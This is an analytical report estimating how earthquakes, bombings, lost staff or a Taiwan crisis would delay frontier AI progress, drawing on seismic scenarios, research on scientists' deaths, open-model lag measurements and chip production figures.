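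AI work is slowly spreading beyond the Bay Area. Mark Muro, a co-author of the 2025 Brookings report, told Route Fifty in *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025) that the Bay Area still dominates the industry, although he saw "quite legitimate diffusion" to other cities. Judging by the locations of company headquarters, more than half of the people who train frontier models at American companies probably work in the Bay Area. The largest uncertainty in this inference is the share of Google DeepMind's staff who work in London.

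The chips these people use are mostly elsewhere. None of the five largest AI campuses is in California. Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which takes the figure from a SpaceX filing. Engineers in San Francisco already operate such sites remotely. An earthquake in California would leave the chips running, and the trained models could keep serving users while staff dealt with the damage.

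### The odds of a large earthquake

The Bay Area lies on the boundary between two tectonic plates that slide past each other by a few centimeters a year. The faults between them stay locked for decades or centuries and then slip by a meter or more at once. The San Andreas fault runs just west of San Francisco and caused the magnitude 7.9 earthquake of 1906, which killed about 3,000 people, many of them in the fires that followed. The Hayward fault runs along the east side of the bay, under Oakland and Berkeley. It last produced a large earthquake in 1868, and trenches dug across it indicate that such earthquakes occur on average about every 150 years.

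In 2014 a working group of scientists calculated a 33 percent chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.7 on the Hayward fault in the following 30 years, according to *The HayWired Earthquake Scenario* from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes. The table also includes the group's figures for the whole region, and it spreads each probability evenly over the years, as with the forecasts for Taiwan.

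| Earthquake | 2014–2043 | Per year | In any five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6.7 or more, anywhere in the Bay Area | 72% | 4.2% | 19% |
| Magnitude 7.0 or more, anywhere in the Bay Area | 51% | 2.4% | 11% |
| Magnitude 6.7 or more, Hayward fault | 33% | 1.3% | 6% |

The chance of a damaging Bay Area earthquake in a given year is thus nearly 5 percent, the lowest forecast for an invasion of Taiwan. The earthquake estimate is also more reliable, because it is based on measured plate movement and centuries of past earthquakes, while the odds of war are the guesses of a few hundred forecasters. But damaging earthquakes vary widely in severity. The magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 killed 63 people and closed the Bay Bridge for a month. Its epicenter was closer to Silicon Valley than to San Francisco, yet most of the valley's technology companies were working again within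 days.

### A magnitude 7.0 earthquake under Oakland

To plan for an earthquake worse than the one in 1989, USGS and its partners studied in detail what a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward fault would do. In their HayWired scenario, the earthquake strikes at 4:18 p.m. on a weekday in April, with its epicenter in Oakland, about 12 kilometers from central San Francisco. More than 7 million people live in the region.

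An earthquake on the Hayward Fault could kill 800 people and injure 18,000, according to KTVU's *Next quake on Hayward Fault would be disastrous, researchers say*. About 400 fires could destroy the equivalent of 50,000 homes. Temblor's *USGS forecasts 400 fires, 20,000 people trapped in elevators, 400,000 homeless* reports that up to 400,000 people would be unable to use their homes and that total losses would probably exceed $100 billion. Strong aftershocks would continue for years, some of them under cities that the first earthquake had spared.

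Crews could restore electricity to most customers within days, though the hardest-hit parts of the East Bay might wait weeks. Water would take the longest of any utility to restore, because the fault crosses thousands of old pipes that break when the ground shifts. Some East Bay residents could be without tap water for six months.

The scenario puts the worst damage in the East Bay, across the water from the labs' main offices, though many of their employees live there. A repeat of the 1906 earthquake would shake San Francisco and the peninsula harder. In *When the Big One Strikes Again* (2006), Charles Kircher and colleagues estimated that building collapses in such an earthquake would kill 800 people if it struck at night and 3,400 if it struck during the day, in an area with about 10 million residents.

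### The effect on one lab

Anthropic's 5,300 employees can serve as an example. Suppose that all of them lived in the Bay Area and faced the average resident's risk. The expected number of deaths in the HayWired scenario would be

5,300 × 800 ÷ 7,000,000 = 0.6

The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The last row applies the death rate at Hiroshima, where about 140,000 of some 350,000 people had died by the end of 1945.

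| Event | Share of residents | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|
| HayWired, killed | 0.01% | fewer than 1 |
| HayWired, injured | 0.26% | about 14 |
| HayWired, unable to use their homes | 5.7% | about 300 |
| Repeat of 1906 by day, killed | 0.03% | about 2 |
| Nuclear bomb with Hiroshima's death rate, killed | 40% | about 2,100 |

A lab could lose a larger share of its people than the city average, because colleagues work in the same few buildings. If an office collapsed during working hours, hundreds of them could die even if deaths across the city were no higher than the scenario predicts. OpenAI's main offices are in Mission Bay, on land made by filling in part of the bay, and loose fill can behave like a liquid during strong shaking. Modern buildings there stand on piles that reach firmer ground, and California's building code aims to keep a new office standing in a major earthquake,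 even if it is unusable afterwards. A collapse is therefore unlikely, but it is the most plausible way for an earthquake to kill a large part of a lab's staff.

Much more likely, a lab would lose working time. Employees would have to find relatives, repair homes and look after children whose schools had closed, and engineers would have to inspect the offices before anyone went back in. To take invented and rather pessimistic numbers, suppose a quarter of the staff could do no work for two months and the rest could do none for two weeks. The average loss would be

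0.25 × 2 months + 0.75 × 0.5 months = 0.9 months

or a little less than a month of the lab's work. The quarter is already more than four times the share of residents who could not use their homes in HayWired. The lab could also fly key people and their families to another city within days.

A disaster that killed 40 percent of the staff would do a different kind of damage, because some knowledge might be lost with them. The amount would depend on how many people shared each skill. Suppose training a frontier model takes 100 distinct skills and three people at the lab have each one. If deaths fall at random, the chance that all three die is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, so the lab would lose about six skills on average. With five people for each skill, it would lose about one. But people who share a skill tend to sit together. If the members of each group all survived or all died, the lab would lose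 an average of 40 skills, regardless of group size.

Employees on other continents would protect a lab's know-how much better than extra people in the same office. Some of that know-how would also survive at competitors, since researchers often move between labs, but a nuclear explosion in San Francisco could hit several labs at once. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such an explosion is. If it were an attack by another country, it would probably be the start of a much larger catastrophe.

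### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

The history of German universities offers some evidence on whether research suffers more from losing people or buildings, because they lost both within twelve years. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Some departments lost more than half of their scientists, while others lost none. From 1940, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. Departments' losses did not depend on how well their research was going, so later differences between them are likely to be effects of the losses.

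In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used this to compare the two kinds of loss in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments. He measured output by publications, expressed in standard deviations, a unit based on how much departments usually differ.

| Loss | Effect at first | Effect decades later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | −0.2 standard deviations | persisted |
| 10% of buildings and equipment | −0.05 standard deviations | none |

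If departments follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations takes an average department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, while a drop of 0.05 takes it only to the 48th. The bombed departments had caught up by the early 1960s, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Part of the reason is that good researchers attract others, so a department without them makes weaker hires.

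This suggests that a lab could recover fairly quickly from losing its offices. It is weaker evidence about losing data centers, because AI researchers can do very little without chips, whereas a mathematician in the 1930s needed only a library and a blackboard. That hardly matters for the Bay Area, since most of the chips are in other states. A lab is also richer than any university in postwar Germany. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on its staff of about 110 in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards, according to Ingham. A company that pays an average of £2.3 million per person can fill vacancies faster than a physics department in Göttingen could. If it hires from other labs, though, those labs will have vacancies to fill.

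The larger problem with the comparison is that Waldinger measured the loss to a department, whereas this report concerns the loss to a whole field. Most of the dismissed scientists survived, and many continued their work abroad. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' areas of chemistry. Germany lost far more than science as a whole did. An earthquake would deprive the field of any researchers it killed, but those it drove out of San Francisco would likewise take their knowledge to Seattle, New York or London.

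### When a leading scientist dies

For deaths, the best evidence comes from the life sciences. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, studied 112 eminent researchers who died early and unexpectedly. It compared their co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After a death, the surviving co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The drop was no larger for co-authors at the same university than for those far away, but it was larger for those who worked on similar topics. Losing the star's ideas seems to have mattered more than losing a nearby colleague.

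Companies may depend more on particular teams. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records to follow American inventors whose co-inventors had died young. Eight years after the death, the survivors had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, than comparable inventors. Long-time co-inventors apparently have a working relationship that neither can quickly rebuild with a new partner. A frontier lab, where dozens of people coordinate a training run that lasts months, probably has many such relationships.

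A prominent researcher's death can set back their team but help their field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, collaborators published less in the scientists' areas, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to compete with a dominant figure.

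If a Bay Area lab lost its leaders, competitors would have even stronger reasons than those newcomers to move in, since they would gain customers as well as citations. But the newcomers could read everything the dead scientists had published, while frontier labs keep many of their training methods secret. Each of those deaths also left the rest of the field unharmed, whereas if 40 percent of a lab died in a day, most of the people who would normally take over from a dead colleague would be dead or grieving too. The 5 to 15 percent losses are therefore a minimum for the survivors of a mass-casualty disaster, and adding them up person by person would not give a sensible total.

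### Does the cluster make researchers better?

A disaster that scattered the Bay Area's researchers could slow their work even if nobody died, because they may be more productive near each other. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors and found that they produced more and better patents after moving to a city with many others in their field. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69 percent of the country's inventors in that field.

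The size of the effect is easy to miss behind the word "significant". By Moretti's estimate, an inventor's yearly patents rise with the size of the cluster to the power of 0.0676. If a disaster forced an inventor to move to a cluster a tenth as large, output would become

0.1^0.0676 = 0.86

of what it was before, a loss of 14 percent. Moving to a cluster half as large would cost less than 5 percent. Losses of this size would slow a lab without stopping it.

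The effects Moretti reported may not be real. Michael Wiebe, an economist who reran the analysis, found that one of Moretti's main tests used the wrong statistical model and another contained a coding error. With both corrected, the evidence that larger clusters cause more patents disappeared. The journal that published the original has accepted Wiebe's comment, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. Inventors in large clusters still patent more, but perhaps only because productive people move there.

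Wiebe's correction removes the best-known estimate of how much researchers lose by dispersing, but it doesn't show that they lose nothing. The patents date from 1971 to 2007, and AI labs rarely patent their most valuable methods. Conversations between people at different labs may matter more when labs don't publish their work. On the present evidence, a researcher who moved from San Francisco to Seattle with the same team and access to chips would probably lose little after the first few months.

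### Cities rebuilt after bombing

The Bay Area itself would probably recover. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein tracked the populations of 114 Japanese cities and found that most of the bombed ones regained their population rank within about 15 years. Nagasaki was back on its prewar growth path by around 1960 and Hiroshima by around 1975. In a 2008 paper, they found that bombed cities also typically recovered the same industries as before.

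Survivors had reasons to return, since they owned land there and had relatives nearby, and the harbors and railway lines were still in the same places. San Francisco's universities, investors and thousands of technology companies would similarly draw people back after an earthquake.

Fifteen years is a very long time for AI progress, which depends on how soon the labs recover rather than the city. Japanese shipbuilders had to wait for a shipyard, but a lab can rent offices in another city within weeks and use the same data centers as before. Its work could therefore recover long before San Francisco did, and might recover faster if the staff did not wait to go home. The Japanese study also measured population, which can recover even when a city has lost its most skilled people, as the German universities did.

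### The year everyone worked from home

Frontier labs suddenly lost the use of their offices during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 16, 2020, six Bay Area counties ordered residents to stay at home, and the labs closed their buildings. OpenAI did most of the work on GPT-3, then the largest language model of its type, before the order and published it ten weeks after, so its release is weak evidence that labs can work without their offices. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E in January 2021 and its programming model Codex that summer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company during the pandemic. In London, DeepMind's staff finished AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, largely from home.

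None of this shows how much faster the labs would have been in their offices, but studies of other technology workers give some idea. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang et al., 2022) examined the emails, calls and calendars of 61,182 Microsoft employees and found that remote work cut the share of collaboration time spent with colleagues outside their own group by about a quarter. *Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023) studied more than 10,000 professionals at an Asian IT services company. They worked longer hours from home but got slightly less done, so their output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent. A lab whose productivity fell that much for a whole year would lose between one and a little over two months of progress.

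An earthquake would be harder on people than the 2020 lockdown, when their homes were intact and the power, water and internet worked. Labs have also tightened their security since then, and some may no longer let employees access model weights or unreleased code from home. Those labs would have to loosen their rules or open secure offices somewhere else. On the other hand, after an earthquake in Oakland, staff could move to offices in New York, Seattle or London and work together in person, whereas the pandemic closed offices on every continent. AI systems that take over part of the research would not need an office.

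## What survives elsewhere: published research, open weights and labs in other countries

If a disaster stopped every lab in the Bay Area, developers elsewhere would still have the published research, the open models they had downloaded, and their own staff and chips. How well they carried on would depend on whether they could make progress without a leader to follow and whether the disaster had also cut off their supply of chips.

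### Published research and the skills it leaves out

A skilled team can sometimes reproduce an AI system from very little information. DeepMind presented the results of its protein model AlphaFold 2 in November 2020 but did not publish the full method until the following July. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing the model within seven months.

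DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, took even less time to match a new kind of language model. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. It gave few other details and hid the model's steps from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later, on January 20, 2025, and published its weights and a paper on the method. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a tenth as many as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

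Part of the explanation may be what Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Once one lab has shown that something works, others know it is worth pursuing. This knowledge would survive the loss of the leading labs, because people elsewhere would remember what those labs' models could do.

Reproduction takes longer when a team is doing something for the first time. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, structure and training data mix. Meta released a deliberate reproduction, OPT-175B, two years later. Other labs had trained models of that size by then, so it could have been done sooner. Meta also published its engineers' logbook. The run used 992 chips for about two months, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far the weights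 move at each step. They had to judge for themselves when to do this and how much to lower the rate.

The sociologist Harry Collins found an extreme case of such tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. AI methods are easier to write down, since copied code runs much the same way anywhere. But a frontier lab's code is private, and a run on hundreds of thousands of chips can fail in ways that never appear in small experiments.

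Labs also publish less than they used to. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, structure, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Chinese labs have been more open. Moonshot AI, for example, described several changes to the structure of its Kimi K3 model at the model's launch in July 2026. Much of the public record of recent training methods therefore comes from labs that a Bay Area disaster would not damage.

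Nobody has measured how much of the know-how for training a frontier model is missing from the public record, but the spending of smaller labs gives a hint. Epoch AI finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of these experiments must test the labs' own ideas, but the labs could presumably run fewer if papers contained everything they needed to know.

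### What a downloaded model contains

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists three components of an advanced model: the training data, the code that defines its structure, and the weights. Developers who call a model "open" often release only the weights. Others can fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, or use its answers to train another model, but they cannot repeat the original training run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data.

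A few developers release their models' weights, data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for such models, which include OLMo from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle. They are smaller and weaker than the best open-weight models, but they matter for recovery because a new team can learn the whole process from them before attempting something larger.

Weights make a durable backup. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, nobody can recall every copy of a model once the public has downloaded it. But the largest models need serious hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, a common form of compression, the weights fill

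2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold one copy of the model, which a university could manage. Serving the public takes far more chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

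Developers can also use open weights as a starting point. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project that continues training an open model to produce a "sovereign" one for users who want to depend less on foreign developers. The report concedes that most of these users can't own the whole training process, but argues that the origin of the weights hardly matters after a few rounds of further training. This is plausible when the model stays the same size, but a much larger model usually needs a new training run, with the data, skill and chips that requires.

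### How far open models lag behind

The usual measure of open models' lag behind closed ones is the time between the date a closed model first reached a given test score and the release of an open model that matches it. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier, had scored 153.5, so the lag was at least five months.

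This estimate of the lag is imprecise because Epoch AI gives a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6's score. At the low end, GPT-5 had already passed it in August 2025, more than eight months earlier. At the high end, Kimi K2.6 would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then less than seven weeks old. Errors in different models' scores are probably correlated, so the lag is less uncertain than these extremes suggest, but an estimate for a single model could easily be off by a couple of months.

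Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applied the same approach to scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for general ability and for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The essay *How far behind are open models* compared nine tests with public questions to eight with private ones. The table gives their results and Mozilla's estimate, which is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

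| Test | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Artificial Analysis scores, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | best at each time | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | best available | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
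| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Nine public tests, 2026 | best available | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests, 2026 | best available | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open models do well on public tests partly because their developers trained them for those tests. Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat the closed model Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot selected (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Private tests are probably the better guide to how much a disaster would set back AI progress, because recovery would require new work rather than familiar exercises.

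Mozilla's estimate shows what a lag means in practice. The length of task that closed models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed models can handle tasks

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

times as long as the best open ones can. Losing the closed models would be a setback for users, but a survivable one.

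Whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that on the Artificial Analysis index, the gap shrank from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. In the comparison of public and private tests, however, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. Around the middle of 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend line to project when the gap would close. Raschka published on the projected date, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind.

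All these figures compare release dates, so they leave out models that the leading labs have finished but not released. If a lab had been using a new model internally for three months when disaster struck, followers with a measured lag of four months would be seven months behind.

Future open releases are also less certain than the copies people have already downloaded. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have both wavered over whether to keep their best models closed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source in July 2026, but a government can reverse such a commitment, particularly in a crisis.

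### Labs outside the Bay Area and the chips they can use

The open models in Raschka's comparison also show how far developers outside the Bay Area have come. These developers would still have their code, data and staff as well as their weights, so they would be in a much better position than someone who had only downloaded the weights.

| Developer | Home | Main sources of compute |
|---|---|---|
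| Amazon, Microsoft | Seattle area | their own data centers, mostly in the United States |
| Google DeepMind | London | Google's data centers, on several continents |
| Moonshot, Zhipu | Beijing | Nvidia chips in China, rented chips abroad, some Chinese chips |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Hangzhou | the same |
| Mistral | Paris | rented chips and a cluster of its own near Paris |

Google DeepMind is the strongest lab headquartered outside the United States. Before it merged with Google's other AI group in 2023, its London-based team trained Gopher, one of the largest language models of its time, and Chinchilla, a smaller model that outperformed it. Google doesn't publish how it divides the work on its current Gemini models, so it is unclear whether the London staff could train one alone. They would at least have the chips, because Google designs its own and runs them in many countries. The branch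 offices of OpenAI and Anthropic would help less unless they had people with the right experience.

Mistral is far smaller. In June 2025 it announced a cluster of 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips near Paris, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, or a little over 3 percent of Colossus 2. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Both maintain AI expertise in Europe, but neither has enough chips to replace a leading American lab.

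Most of the remaining capacity is Chinese. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. But according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. At the end of 2025, China's AI chips came to about two million H100-equivalents, only a third more than Colossus 2 has today. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 of these, roughly a third.

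Chinese labs also rent computing power. Epoch AI notes that US export rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centers outside China, with some restrictions. Even so, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

A Bay Area disaster could ease this shortage for some surviving labs. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped work for a year, the cloud companies that own their chips would look for other customers, and a lab in Seattle or London could rent far more chips than it can now. Chinese labs might also rent some, if the US government allowed it.

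The Chinese labs are also clustered, with four of the main ones, including the makers of Kimi and GLM, in Beijing and Hangzhou. If their open models disappeared from Raschka's comparison and Ergo were the best one left, the lag would nearly double, from about three months to six. As AI has spread, it has gained a second center and several minor ones, which is much better than having only one, but it is still far from evenly distributed across the world.

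### Could the followers keep their pace without leaders?

The lags were measured while the leaders were still working, so they show how long followers take to reach a level that someone else has already reached. After a disaster, the followers would have to go beyond that level on their own, and they might progress more slowly.

Suppose followers are L months behind, and without the leaders they advance at a fraction r of the leaders' former speed. They need L ÷ r months to reach the level that the leaders had attained when disaster struck. After t months, the gap between them and the point the leaders would have reached is

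L + (1 − r) × t

If the followers start four months behind (L = 4) and progress at the leaders' former pace (r = 1), they stay four months behind where the leaders would have been. At half that pace (r = 0.5), they need eight months to reach the leaders' last level, and after two years the gap has grown to 16 months. The followers' speed therefore matters more in the long run than their initial lag.

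One reason to expect a slowdown is that followers use distillation, which means sending a leader's stronger model many questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a submission to a congressional committee, according to Just Security.

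Anthropic concluded that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these labs and supports export controls against them. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from its exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected 1.2 billion, less than a third of the four billion or so that a developer needs to transfer R1's abilities to a smaller model. The exchanges Anthropic detected could therefore explain a good part of MiniMax's progress but not much of DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek may have taken a lot more from other companies.

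Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues instead that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3, and that Moonshot succeeded by doing the same work on data, methods and training tasks as the American labs. Moonshot says that changes to K3's structure, together with better training methods and data, made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into ability. One of those changes belongs to a family of designs that academics developed. Researchers introduced a closely related method in late 2024, and by mid-2026 frontier models were using such designs. Progress of this kind could continue without OpenAI or Anthropic.

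The amount of compute behind each model suggests that both copying and skill contribute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150, and came out nearly six months later. Training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months, which accounts for a factor of less than two over six months. The rest must come from distillation, an efficient design, errors in the estimates and training aimed at the tests, and nobody outside Moonshot can say in what proportions.

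Followers could keep distilling the leaders' models for a while after a disaster. If an earthquake closed the Bay Area's offices but spared the data centers in other states, those models would keep answering questions. But followers would eventually exhaust what they could learn this way. In DeepSeek's own experiments, cited by Epoch AI, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics test. A somewhat smaller model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 percent, and a very small one 28.9 percent. A distilled model can occasionally outperform the model it learned from, but distillation mostly helps followers approach the level the leaders had reached. Going further requires new ideas, experiments and large amounts of reinforcement learning.

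Many of the most important ideas have come from the leading labs. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with the modern language model, scaling laws (the formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models. It attributes this to their greater compute, since testing an idea often takes many chips, and to the salaries they can pay. Interconnects adds that catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next paradigm. A lab organized around catching up might need time to learn how to invent.

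On the other hand, the leading labs' advantage in compute and salaries would end if those labs were lost. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the lost labs' customers moved to the surviving labs, the survivors' revenue could multiply, along with their budgets for chips and staff. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also developed methods that others have adopted.

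Follower labs with enough chips would probably slow down without the leaders, but they would be unlikely to lose most of their speed for long.

### Chips from the same fabs

Nearly every lab in the table above trains on chips that TSMC made. Google's TPUs, Amazon's AI chips and Nvidia's GPUs are all made mainly in Taiwan. The main exception is Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips and increasingly has them made in China.

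Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each of Huawei's is also much weaker. In H100-equivalents, the comparison is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8 percent

and even Epoch AI's most favorable assumptions raise Huawei's share only to 6 percent. A separate estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* also arrives at about 4 percent for 2026, although it assumes that Huawei makes two million chips.

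Some of that 4 percent depends on foreign suppliers. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million HBM stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. About 510,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which a Chinese company could supply but which limits the work the chips are good at. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

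The processor dies are less of a problem, because Huawei's newest chips rely mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints circuits with machines of an older type, many of them from ASML, and has trouble reaching a good yield. Huawei seems to have adapted by shrinking each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters. At the higher of the invented defect rates used earlier, this would raise the share of flawless dies from 14 to 30 percent.

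Chinese chips are also harder to train on. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, of which two were trained on Chinese chips. That would probably change if Chinese labs had no alternative. Epoch AI thinks heavier use by demanding labs would expose the faults in Huawei's software and help the company fix them.

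### Which disasters the backups cover

Because research, models and chips are spread across many places, AI progress is well protected against the loss of the Bay Area's labs. Several surviving developers would be within months of the best released models, and the chips that the lost labs had rented in other states would still be running. If security rules allowed it, the lost labs' remaining staff could also build on copies of their own models in other regions, which would put them ahead of anyone starting from an open model. Losing a single large campus would be easier to recover from, since its researchers would survive too.

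The same backups would do little if Taiwan's fabs were lost. Every lab would keep its knowledge and its installed chips, but the supply of new chips would collapse for all of them at once. Plants outside Taiwan would help somewhat, and Huawei could at best keep making less than 4 percent of what Nvidia had made. Spreading ten capable labs across five countries doesn't protect them if they all depend on chips from Taiwan, just as a second availability zone did not help Amazon's customers when drones hit both zones.

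A war over Taiwan would hinder the spread of AI more than an earthquake there. The United States and China, which have nearly all the compute used to train notable models, would be on opposite sides or close to it. American companies might stop renting chips to Chinese labs, and both governments might stop their labs from publishing. China's own chip industry would not help it much at first. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

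The protection could improve by the end of the decade. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be small compared with Nvidia's expected output that year, but equal to between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output. If those assumptions hold, the world would still have a large source of new AI chips after a disaster in Taiwan in 2030, though most of them would probably go to Chinese labs.

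## How long a regional loss would delay AI progress

An earthquake in California, a wrecked campus in Tennessee and an invasion of Taiwan would do different kinds of damage, but they can be compared by the delay each would cause. The delay is the extra time the world would need to reach a given level of compute or capability. The calculations below are illustrative rather than forecasts, and they assume that compute would have kept growing at a steady rate without the disaster.

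### How fast compute grows

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

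The stock has recently grown a little faster than sales. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and by the end of that year chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

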